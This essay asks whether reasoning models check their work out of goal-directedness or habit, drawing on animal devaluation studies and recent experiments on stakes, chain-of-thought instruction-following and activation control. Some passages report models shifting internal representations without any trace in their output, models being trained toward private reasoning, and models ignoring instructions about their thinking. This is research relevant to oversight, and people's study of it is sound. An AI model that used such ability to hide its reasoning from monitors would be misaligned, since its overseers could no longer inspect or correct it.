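Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a second group an aversion to the free food. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams created the aversion by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats went back to the lever, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

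Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two were about equally strong, so the difference wasn't due to general queasiness. Pressing the lever produced no food during the first test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now had a bad result. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

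*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test in which an animal that has learned to press for food starts to get the same food whether or not it presses. The animal then presses less.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that spoiling the food makes rats press less after moderate training but not after much longer training, suggesting that the pressing has become a habit. Adams discovered this result and others repeated it. Reasoning models' very long training might also have made their checking a habit, though the effect of long training is less reliable than it once seemed. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found no habit even after extensive training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts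 to produce habits in people through repetition.

The test can also make goal-directed actions look like habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this happens when the experimenter doesn't reduce the reward's value enough. Someone who still somewhat likes the food has a reason to keep pressing.

### The goal of the training and the goal of the model

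Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a more general criterion in *Discovering Agents*: an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left.

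If the cheese moves so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, the mouse will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips. In contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat passes if we count the process that created it as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the trained policy, because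 it no longer changes.

The training of the primes model can have a goal that the model lacks. Training with a different answer key would have produced a different model, so the training is directed at whatever the key rewards. It doesn't follow that the trained model checks 119 in order to get the total right.

Still, a language model differs somewhat from a thermostat, because a user can tell it that something has changed. There is no way to tell a thermostat that the heater now cools the room. A model takes text as input, so a user can write that mistakes now have more serious consequences. If the model responds sensibly, it is adapting without any new training or change to its parameters.

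Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about a change through repeated trials, but Adams and Dickinson's test doesn't allow this. The stricter test is more useful for a trained model, because almost any policy would change with enough further training. It is also easy to arrange, because a model that answers a single question and gets no feedback can't relearn anything, much like a rat at a lever that produces no food.

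*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' verdict can depend on how one draws the causal diagram, and prefers a graded measure. A graded measure seems right for checking, since a model might respond to some changes and ignore others.

### What the tests would look like for a check

Telling the primes model that a rough figure will do is like spoiling the animal's food. Giving it a list that the user has already verified is like providing the food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed reasoner should check 119 less in both cases, and more if an error would be serious. The theory of metareasoning predicts the same. Telling the model to check less would not test whether it is goal-directed, because it could obey without considering what checking achieves.

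### Experiments that change the stakes

Experiments that change the stakes and then count a model's checks seem to be rare. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 mostly measures how well models write or how often they decline to answer.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came close to a devaluation experiment. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted 94% of the choices set aside to test it. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's ranking.

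If the models worked for outcomes as rats work for food, they should have written better entries for prizes they preferred. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the prizes. Excluding ties, the panel chose the entry written for the preferred prize 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The models could do better work. When the prompt stressed how important the competition was and how well the model had to perform, its entries won 76.8% of their comparisons. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its entries won 61.2%. Words that called for effort improved the writing but making the result more valuable did not, which looks more like responding to a cue than pursuing a goal.

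The one partial exception was that the models wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful, which shows they didn't simply ignore the prizes. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this might be a trained response too.

It is hard to know how much we can infer about checking from this. A model could have the goal of answering correctly without having any goal about how an imaginary sponsor spends its money. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' warning also applies, because a prize that a model ranks highly in a questionnaire may have very little value to it in a competition it takes to be fictional.

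Penalties for wrong answers are closer to the primes example. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that thinks it is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, but if λ is 10, it should answer only when it is more than 91% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even on difficult questions where they would have done better to decline. Explicitly telling them to consider their uncertainty made almost no difference.

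That experiment didn't count checks either, but larger penalties had little effect on accuracy. This suggests that either the models didn't respond by checking more or the extra checks didn't help.

Other results are more mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that frontier models declined more often as the penalty grew, but their choices didn't maximize their score. They chose better when they faced the decision on its own, or when the experimenters split it into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This suggests that part of the problem is putting the steps together. A model might be able to work out what a penalty implies but not do so while answering the question.

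The same paper reports an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues that separates the goal of training from the goal of the model fairly well. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the models did better at high penalties than a simple cut-off applied from outside. A single model that was given the penalty each time responded only weakly to it. The training process could therefore adapt to a penalty, but the trained model mostly couldn't. Kenton and colleagues describe the thermostat in the same way.

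There is better evidence that models respond to their own doubts. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence predicted whether they would decline a question, and so did a separate measure of their confidence. This is half of what goal-directed reasoning requires. A goal-directed reasoner should be more willing to check when she is unsure, but how unsure she has to be should also depend on how bad a mistake would be.

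Very little of this work varies the resources that thinking requires. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) changed a setting meant to control how hard a model thinks, and found that the length of the chain of thought hardly changed on arithmetic. It concludes that training largely determines how models divide their thinking among problems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared problems whose checks required fewer or more resources, but it measured how much a model uses a check's result, not whether the model decides to check.

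### Checks that rarely change the answer

Even without changing the stakes, researchers can examine whether models check where checking is useful. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each place where a model reached a possible answer and counted all the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

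More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A check that only confirms an answer may still have been worth doing, so such checks don't establish that the models check out of habit. Most training doesn't penalize a model for using more tokens, so if its only aim is to get the reward, a check that corrects one answer in fifty is worth doing at almost any length. A rat would presumably also press a lever that rarely produced food if pressing took no time or effort.

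Kang and colleagues also found that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a first answer is more likely to be wrong. This is harder to reconcile with a goal, but it isn't decisive. Easy problems may be easier to check, and a model may have less room left for checking after a long attempt at a hard problem.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models to imitate chains of thought that they had cut off at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The models that learned from the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those that learned from the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and the later reflections for only 0.3. A model can therefore learn to check a lot and become more accurate, even if the checks contribute little to the gain.

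### Learning when to use what a model already has

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, suspected that base models already have mechanisms for steps such as verifying a result and backtracking, and that training mainly teaches them when to use these mechanisms. They tested nine reasoning models, each paired with the base model it came from. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four by distillation, and one with both.

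For each pair, they built a hybrid of the two models:

1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activity as it wrote, and had a small network sort its sentences into between 5 and 15 types.
2. They ran the same text through the base model and found the places where it would have written a different next token. For each type of sentence, they trained a vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the base model's internal activity to push it towards the reasoning model's choice.
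3. They had the base model answer new problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activity picked a type, and the vector for that type nudged the base model.

They then measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

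For example, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved 69.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems, the reasoning model solved 97.2%, and the hybrid solved 95.5%. The hybrid therefore closed about 94% of the gap between the other two. On two harder sets, the hybrid of the same two models closed 60% and 49% of the gap.

The average recovery was about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled models, but the results in their table average to 11% only if the model with mixed training is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Either way, the large difference suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ways of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their method may just have failed to find good vectors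 for the distilled models.

The timing seems to matter. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid nudged only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, recovery was about 77% with the full method. When Venhoff and colleagues nudged at random places instead, the larger model's recovery fell to 28%, and the smaller model did worse than its base model. Choosing the type of nudge at random reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%.

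However, the hybrid can't time the nudges itself. It needs the reasoning model at every token to show where the two models differ and to select the type of nudge. They may differ for reasons other than timing, such as the reasoning model having more information about the problem. The vectors were also trained on the reasoning model's tokens. So the 76% may include some help that isn't about timing, though a handful of vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems.

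More importantly for the question of goals, the experiment doesn't show what the timing depends on. If the reasoning model signals that it is time to verify 119, the hybrid receives the same signal whether a goal or a habit produced it.

### Whether training favours the useful behaviours

If training taught models to check in pursuit of right answers, one might expect the behaviours it makes more common to be the ones that go with right answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that they mostly aren't. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models on six benchmarks, three of which involved images, and had GPT-4o label each response for nine behaviours. They define the lift of a behaviour $b$ as

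$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

The table shows four of the nine behaviours. The lift is for text-only models. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between attempts at the same problem with and without the behaviour. It comes from a further experiment, in which a small reasoning model answered each of 250 maths problems eight times.

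| Behaviour | How often in reasoning models | How often in ordinary models | Lift, in points | Same problem, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | About equal | About equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

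Training barely changes the behaviour with by far the highest lift in this table. Some of that lift may be an artefact, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it judged whether a model's confidence fitted its reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, so it wasn't just marking right answers, but having the answer could still have affected its labels.

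Expressing doubt may still be useful despite its low lift. A person who checks when her work looks wrong will do most of her checking in her worst attempts, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. The negative figure for doubt disappears when attempts at the same problem are compared, which removes differences in difficulty. But this comparison doesn't account for some attempts at a problem going worse than others.

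Self-correction looks more useful. Among responses in which GPT-4o found a failure, those with a self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in the right answer. When responses to the same problem are compared, the difference is also larger for the reasoning model, at 26.7 points against 7.8 for its ordinary counterpart. The reasoning model's self-corrections may therefore be better placed as well as more frequent, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' claim about timing.

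But rewards don't explain all of the increase, and much of what looks like careful checking can evidently come from imitating examples. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. After learning from examples but before any reinforcement learning, the reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version.

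### Telling a goal from a reflex

The evidence that a model has learned when to check is consistent with two explanations. Either the model checks in order to get the answer right, or certain situations trigger a check and training has kept the triggers that tended to lead to rewards. Such a reflex could respond to the form of the number, the kind of problem and the model's own uncertainty, and it would look goal-directed on any problem similar to those in training.

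So far the results on stakes fit the reflex reading somewhat better. Penalties and prizes mostly had little effect, while wording that called for effort had more. But most of these experiments didn't measure checking, and frontier models did respond to penalties in at least one of them. The results on timing don't favour either reading.

An experiment could distinguish a goal from a habit by varying the stakes and the usefulness of a check independently. Suppose we stop the chain of thought once the list of eleven candidates is complete. In some runs the question is whether there are more than ten primes between 100 and 150, and in others whether there are more than five. The status of 119 decides the first question, because removing it leaves exactly ten, but it can't affect the second. We also tell the model in half the runs that a mistake would have serious consequences, and in the rest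 that nothing depends on the answer. The table shows how often the model should check 119 in each case.

| What drives the check | More than ten, low stakes | More than ten, high stakes | More than five, low stakes | More than five, high stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the check can achieve | Sometimes | More often | Rarely | Rarely |
| A reflex to doubtful numbers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
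| A reflex to talk of high stakes | Sometimes | More often | Sometimes | More often |

The test needs to show whether the extra checks appear only where they could change the answer. If we changed only the stakes, a model that had learned to write more checks after words like "important" would pass. The two questions differ by a single word, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference in checking. In practice we would need a number larger than 119, since a model may recognise that 119 is 7 × 17 without writing anything down.

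A model could have a goal and still fail this test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability. The model might have the goal of answering correctly, in whatever sense a model can have goals, but fail to recognize that 119 is irrelevant to the second question. We could test this by asking it separately whether the answer depends on 119. If it says no and still checks just as often, a reflex is the better explanation.

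A pass would be harder to interpret if the model's training had included many problems with stated stakes and irrelevant details, because the model could have learned a trigger for each combination. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed the lever for food they disliked, so they couldn't have learned in advance how to respond. For a model, the closest equivalent is to change the value of the answer in a way its training is unlikely to have covered. For example, the user could explain that the total will set the number of chairs at a dinner, where one too many does no harm but one too few leaves a guest standing. An unchecked "eleven" is then safe, and a goal-directed reasoner should look for primes it has missed before it checks whether 119 is prime.

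## Whether models can steer their thinking when asked

People can usually perform voluntary actions on request. A person can raise her arm when a doctor asks her to, but she can't blush on request. So if a reasoning model can't change how it reasons when a user asks, that is evidence that it doesn't steer its reasoning voluntarily.

A model's failure to steer its thinking when asked is weaker evidence against calling the steering goal-directed. The rats that pressed a lever less after coming to dislike the food it delivered passed the test for goal-directed action, though nobody could have asked them to press it. A cyclist keeps her balance with small turns of the handlebars that she may be unable to make on request. Conversely, a model told to check its work could do so by reflex, regardless of what the check would achieve.

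### Instructions about the chain of thought

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions for the chain of thought: write it in a particular language, keep it under a word limit, end it with a fixed disclaimer, put it in JSON (a format for structured data), use only capital letters, or use no commas. A program checked whether the model complied.

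On average, the models followed the instructions in 15.6% of their chains of thought. The best model, Qwen3-235B, did so in 25.0%. When Kwon and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning in the main response under the same instructions, average compliance was 57.3%, and Qwen3-235B reached 78.7%. So the models can often write reasoning in the required form, but they mostly don't do it in the chain of thought.

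None of the six models ever followed the instructions to use JSON or capitals in its chain of thought. They did better on instructions to use a particular language, which DeepSeek-R1 always followed and every model followed more than 27% of the time. But 14 of those 52 instructions were to use English, so a model that always reasoned in English would still score 27%.

A model can reason about an instruction without following it. When Kwon and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, it began by remarking that the user wanted fewer than five words, which already exceeded the limit.

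Across the five sets of questions, the models also tended to comply less where they got fewer answers right. The correlation between accuracy and compliance ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.86 for Qwen3-235B. The correlations stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning, but each rests on only five sets.

When Kwon and colleagues told the models that they had failed and gave them a second attempt, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but stayed below 45% for every model. Compliance with the word limit improved a lot, partly because the models often wrote less on the second attempt anyway.

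These are poor results, but most of the instructions concern the form of the reasoning rather than its direction. Leaving out commas doesn't change what a model considers or checks. Only the word limit has much to do with steering, because a model may have to stop early to meet it. A more direct test would tell the primes model to check 131 before 119, or to stop after two checks.

### What training on instructions changes

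Kwon and colleagues suspect that the models ignore these instructions because of their training. The usual rewards depend on the answer and very little on the reasoning, as with R1-Zero. If they are right, a little training on the reasoning itself should help.

Researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that they had rewritten to follow instructions about how to reason. After 238 examples, its compliance rose from 11% to 27% and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. But the examples used the same six kinds of instruction as the test, so the model might have learned only to follow those six kinds, not to steer its reasoning in general.

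Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training on some kinds of instruction and testing on others. They took DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about grade-school maths problems and had another model rewrite it, for instance as a bulleted plan, in the voice of Albert Einstein, or as a step-by-step elimination. They trained six models on 1,000 to 3,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's compliance in its chain of thought rose from 39% to 76% on a general instruction-following test that included none of the kinds of instruction used in training.

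Six separate habits couldn't produce that result, so the model seems to have learned a general ability to apply instructions to its reasoning. However, its compliance in the final answer fell from 87% to 47%, as if the training had moved the ability from the answer to the reasoning.

Puerto and colleagues restored most of the loss by training two small sets of extra weights, one for reasoning and one for answering. Their software loads the first set, then swaps in the second at the marker that ends the thinking. With this setup, the model complied 76% of the time in its reasoning and 86% in its answers, though gains in compliance can come with worse performance on the task. The results suggest that models can readily learn to reason as instructed. They are weaker evidence that one model can control its reasoning and its answer together, because the software did the switching.

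### Stopping on request

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models comply when asked to answer without reasoning first. Models often write something before an answer that isn't reasoning, such as "The answer is", so they had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five people who labelled the same kind of text agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

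Many models have a setting that turns off their thinking mode. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five models, adding a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, but accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 percentage points.

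The drop in accuracy makes the disobedience harder to interpret. As with the sums of five numbers, a model may need to write something down to get the answer right. If it keeps reasoning after a user tells it not to, it may be prioritizing a correct answer over the instruction. Someone told to multiply 347 by 68 "without thinking" would probably do the same.

The differences between types of question fit this reading. Visible reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions and more common on multiple-choice ones, and on both types the models lost little accuracy when they answered directly. But habit could also explain the pattern. Open-ended questions in the training data may often have come with worked solutions, and a model could reproduce the working whenever it gets such a question. The test for habit would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that reasons to get the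 right answer should stop reasoning if a user says that any number will do, even a wrong one.

### Thinking about aquariums

A model can also follow an instruction about its thinking without any sign of it in the text. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether instructions can change the activations while the model's output stays the same.

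Lindsey told nine of Anthropic's Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other runs, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. The models had to write only the sentence, so any difference between the conditions had to be internal.

To measure it, Lindsey needed to know what "aquariums" looks like inside a model. The method is to record the activations just before the model responds to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtract the average for other words. The remainder is a concept vector, $v$. If $a$ is the list of activations at some token of the copied sentence, the presence of the concept there is the cosine similarity

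$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. The result that matters is the gap between the average similarity under "think" and under "don't think".

All nine models showed a gap, which usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. Even when told not to think about the word, most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, this representation had faded to the normal level by the last layer, which determines the next token. In the oldest models it remained above that level, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word.

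Lindsey then replaced the instruction with a promise to reward the model if it thought about aquariums, or a threat to punish it for doing so. The gap was about as large as with a direct instruction. This looks like sensitivity to results, which the experiments on prizes for good writing mostly failed to find. But no reward ever arrived, and the model could have learned from human writing to treat the promise as a request, since people often ask for things by promising a reward.

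In one control prompt, Lindsey promised the model a reward if the *user* thought about aquariums. The wording was almost the same, but the gap was much smaller or absent. The gap therefore depends on whose thinking earns the reward, not just on the word appearing near a mention of a reward.

### Hitting a target in the activations

In Lindsey's experiment, the user tells the model what to think about. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, set a harder task based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. They showed models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 depending on where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a particular direction. They then told the model to imitate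 one of the labels, without explaining what the labels meant.

They measured success by comparing the activations when the model imitated label 1 with those when it imitated label 0:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average positions along the direction and $s$ is the typical spread. A value of 1 means that the averages lie one standard deviation apart.

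The models could shift their activations along some directions but not others. They did best on a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and better on directions along which their activations vary more. They were also poor at targeting a specific direction. For some of the easier directions, prompts that targeted a different direction usually moved the activations more than prompts that targeted the direction itself.

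The effect was much larger when the model wrote a new sentence than when it processed one that Li and colleagues supplied. This is unsurprising, because a model can write a sentence about helping a neighbour, and reading its own words then produces the activations. People do something similar when they calm down by describing a beach to themselves. The larger effect is the relevant one for a reasoning model, because it writes its own chain of thought.

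Lindsey has a further doubt about the smaller effect. A model that expects to write a certain kind of sentence may prepare for it internally, even if the experimenters then supply a different one. In that case, the shift in activations would be a by-product of this preparation. Lindsey admits that the aquariums experiment has a similar weakness, though its instructions made clear that the word shouldn't appear in the output.

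### Sums in the background

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations in a different way. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand texts. This lets them list the words the model is most disposed to say at any point, including words it never says.

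Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top-ranked word in several layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the instruction, so the model had done more than keep the user's words active.

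Over many such trials, the target often topped the list when the prompt told the model to focus on it, less often when the prompt told the model to ignore it, and almost never when the prompt gave no instruction about it. People similarly have trouble not thinking of a white bear when told not to. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same research, "damn" and "failure" also tend to appear on the list when the unwanted thought appears anyway. These words may reflect a kind of self-monitoring, or they may just be words that often follow a lapse in human writing.

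Gurnee and colleagues also found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This is consistent with Lindsey's controls, which measured the difference in activation between opposite prompts. A mention can make "aquariums" more active in both "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", leaving no gap between them. Because a concept can become active for many reasons, the evidence for control is the gap between opposite instructions.

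### The same effect in small models

A July 2026 study repeated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open-weight models from three families, with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters. All 14 represented the word more when the prompt told them to think about it. The gap was somewhat smaller with incentives, such as a promise to donate to charity or a threat to donate to terrorists, and much smaller with prompts that only mentioned the word.

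To compare models of different sizes, the researchers took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest and divided it by how much it varied from sentence to sentence. They found no clear trend with size, though each family had too few models to rule one out. They concluded that the gap probably comes from a simple attention mechanism rather than metacognition (thinking about one's own thoughts), which would be surprising in such small models.

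Lindsey had already suggested such a mechanism, based on attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The instruction "think about aquariums" might cause the network to tag some of the text as worth attending to, so that more of the representation of "aquariums" reaches the tokens of the copied sentence. "Don't think" would attach a weaker tag. The network may have developed such tags because they help it talk about whatever a user requests.

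The four experiments differ on whether size matters:

| Experiment | Task | Larger or more capable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey | Think about a word while copying a sentence | Usually a smaller gap |
| Replication in open models | The same | No clear trend |
| Li and colleagues | Imitate a label derived from activations | Generally a larger effect |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Think about a concept or do a sum while copying a sentence | Usually more successes |

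The tasks that larger models do better on may be harder. To imitate a label, a model first has to infer from the examples what the label depends on, and to get seven from 3² − 2, it has to calculate. Larger models could be better at both without having more control over their attention.

### Whether a simple mechanism rules out control

The replication gives some reason to doubt that thinking about aquariums on request involves metacognition, though it isn't conclusive, because nobody has yet traced the attention mechanism. Even if the researchers are right, the models may still have control over their thinking. A person can raise her arm on request without representing the nerve signals that lift it, and she can keep a word in mind without thinking about how she does it. If neuroscientists found that she did this by simply boosting the word's representation, nobody would conclude that she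 couldn't do it on purpose.

On Wu's account, a controlled action can have automatic parts, and the tag could be one of them. The tag is a simple means to an aim if it responds to whatever the model is currently trying to do, but only a reflex if it responds just to the phrase "think about".

The evidence is mixed. The strong effect of a bare mention suggests a reflex, while the difference between rewarding the model's thinking and rewarding the user's suggests something that depends on what the prompt means. Gurnee and colleagues also tested Claude without telling it to think about anything. They gave it the same passage after one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model supplied a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared on the list. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, the model had "adjective" on the list at three points while it was still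 reading. The question didn't contain the word, so it must have come from the task, though "adjective" was also the answer the model was about to give.

A better test would separate the usefulness of a thought from both the instruction and the answer. Suppose a prompt tells a model to copy a sentence and then name a city, which must have a famous aquarium if the sentence mentions water but can be any city otherwise. A model that keeps "aquarium" in mind because it is useful should drop it after copying a sentence that doesn't mention water, while a model that is only reacting to the word would keep it in mind.

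Even a good result on that test would not show that a model can choose what to think about, which is part of directing one's reasoning. In nearly all of these experiments, the user supplies the subject and the model only has to keep it active. A tag could keep 119 active in the same way once something had picked it out, but the primes model also had to pick 119 from a list of eleven numbers without being told which one to doubt.

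## What separates acting on one's thoughts from acting on the world

A thinker might pick out 119 without being told to, do so in order to get the total right, and still be doing something different in kind from opening a door. There are several things the difference might consist in:

- A thought leaves everything outside the thinker as it was.
- A thought is worth having only because of some later act.
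- A thinker can take back a mistaken thought.
- Other agents don't get in the way of a thought.
- A thinker has to understand the problem but not the world around it.

Each of these five differences might separate two kinds of act, or it might be a matter of degree or depend only on what the thinker happens to be connected to. Silent arithmetic and opening a door differ in all five ways, so comparing them can't show which differences matter. Cases that differ in only some of these ways are more useful.

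### Changing nothing outside

A person can multiply 7 by 17 in her head, on paper or aloud. Writing the sum leaves marks and saying it makes a sound that others may hear, while doing it in her head changes nothing that anyone else would notice. But she is doing the same sum for the same reason in all three cases.

Jenkins, in *Reasoning's relation to bodily action*, argues against the view that speech only accompanies thinking that goes on inside. Suppose someone who is trying to work out whether 119 is prime says "seven seventeens are 119". If she had already judged this silently and the words only express the judgement, it is unclear why she says them. She might want to inform someone, but she may be alone. She isn't speaking for no reason either, as people sometimes doodle during a talk. Her whole purpose may be to find out whether 119 is prime. Jenkins concludes that saying the words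 can itself be making the judgement, just as a wink can be a signal to an accomplice.

People can judge without speaking and speak without judging, but Jenkins argues that this shows only that judging and speaking are different types of event. A particular act of speaking could still be a judgment, just as a particular wink can be a signal even though people can wink without signalling. This seems right, though the argument from purpose is less secure, because someone doing a sum might talk to herself to keep the figures in mind without realising that this is why she is talking. Even then, speaking is part of how she does the sum, and it changes something outside her. If Frankfort is right about silent speech, doing the sum silently may differ from doing it aloud only in that the brain cancels the command to move.

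In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) question where a person's mind ends. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes anything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the museum's address on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, as Inga did before she recalled it, because the entry explains his actions in the same way that her memory explains hers. If they are right, Otto acts on his own mind when he writes down a new address, whereas on the ordinary view the same pen movements only change an object he carries.

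Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is reliably there when he needs it, but they don't count every useful object. Reliability comes in degrees, since a person might carry a calculator every day, most days or once a year. On this view, there may be no sharp line where a mind stops.

Whether a reasoning step changes anything outside the thinker depends on where we say the thinker ends and what she is connected to. Hanna and Corrado assume that thought actions leave the environment unchanged, which is a modeling choice and a reasonable one for many purposes.

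### Borrowed worth

Checking a total of 119 is pointless if nobody will use it, but plenty of outward acts also depend on later ones for their value. Buying a train ticket, for example, is pointless for someone who isn't going to travel. The ticket helps by letting the traveller board the train, whereas the check helps only by improving what the thinker goes on to decide or say.

Outward acts can also help a person think. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players rotate and shift falling shapes to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the player closer to a physical goal, and epistemic if its main function is to make her thinking easier or more reliable by reducing what she has to remember, the number of mental steps she needs, or her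 chance of a mistake.

They recorded the timing of every keystroke and compared the players with a program that chose a place for each piece and then made only the moves needed to get it there. A shape with four orientations would need between zero and three turns, or 1.5 on average, but the players turned such shapes more often. They occasionally turned a piece within a tenth of a second of its appearing, while part of it was still hidden above the screen. They were also more likely to turn a partly hidden piece if the visible part could have belonged to several shapes. Turning it revealed the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.

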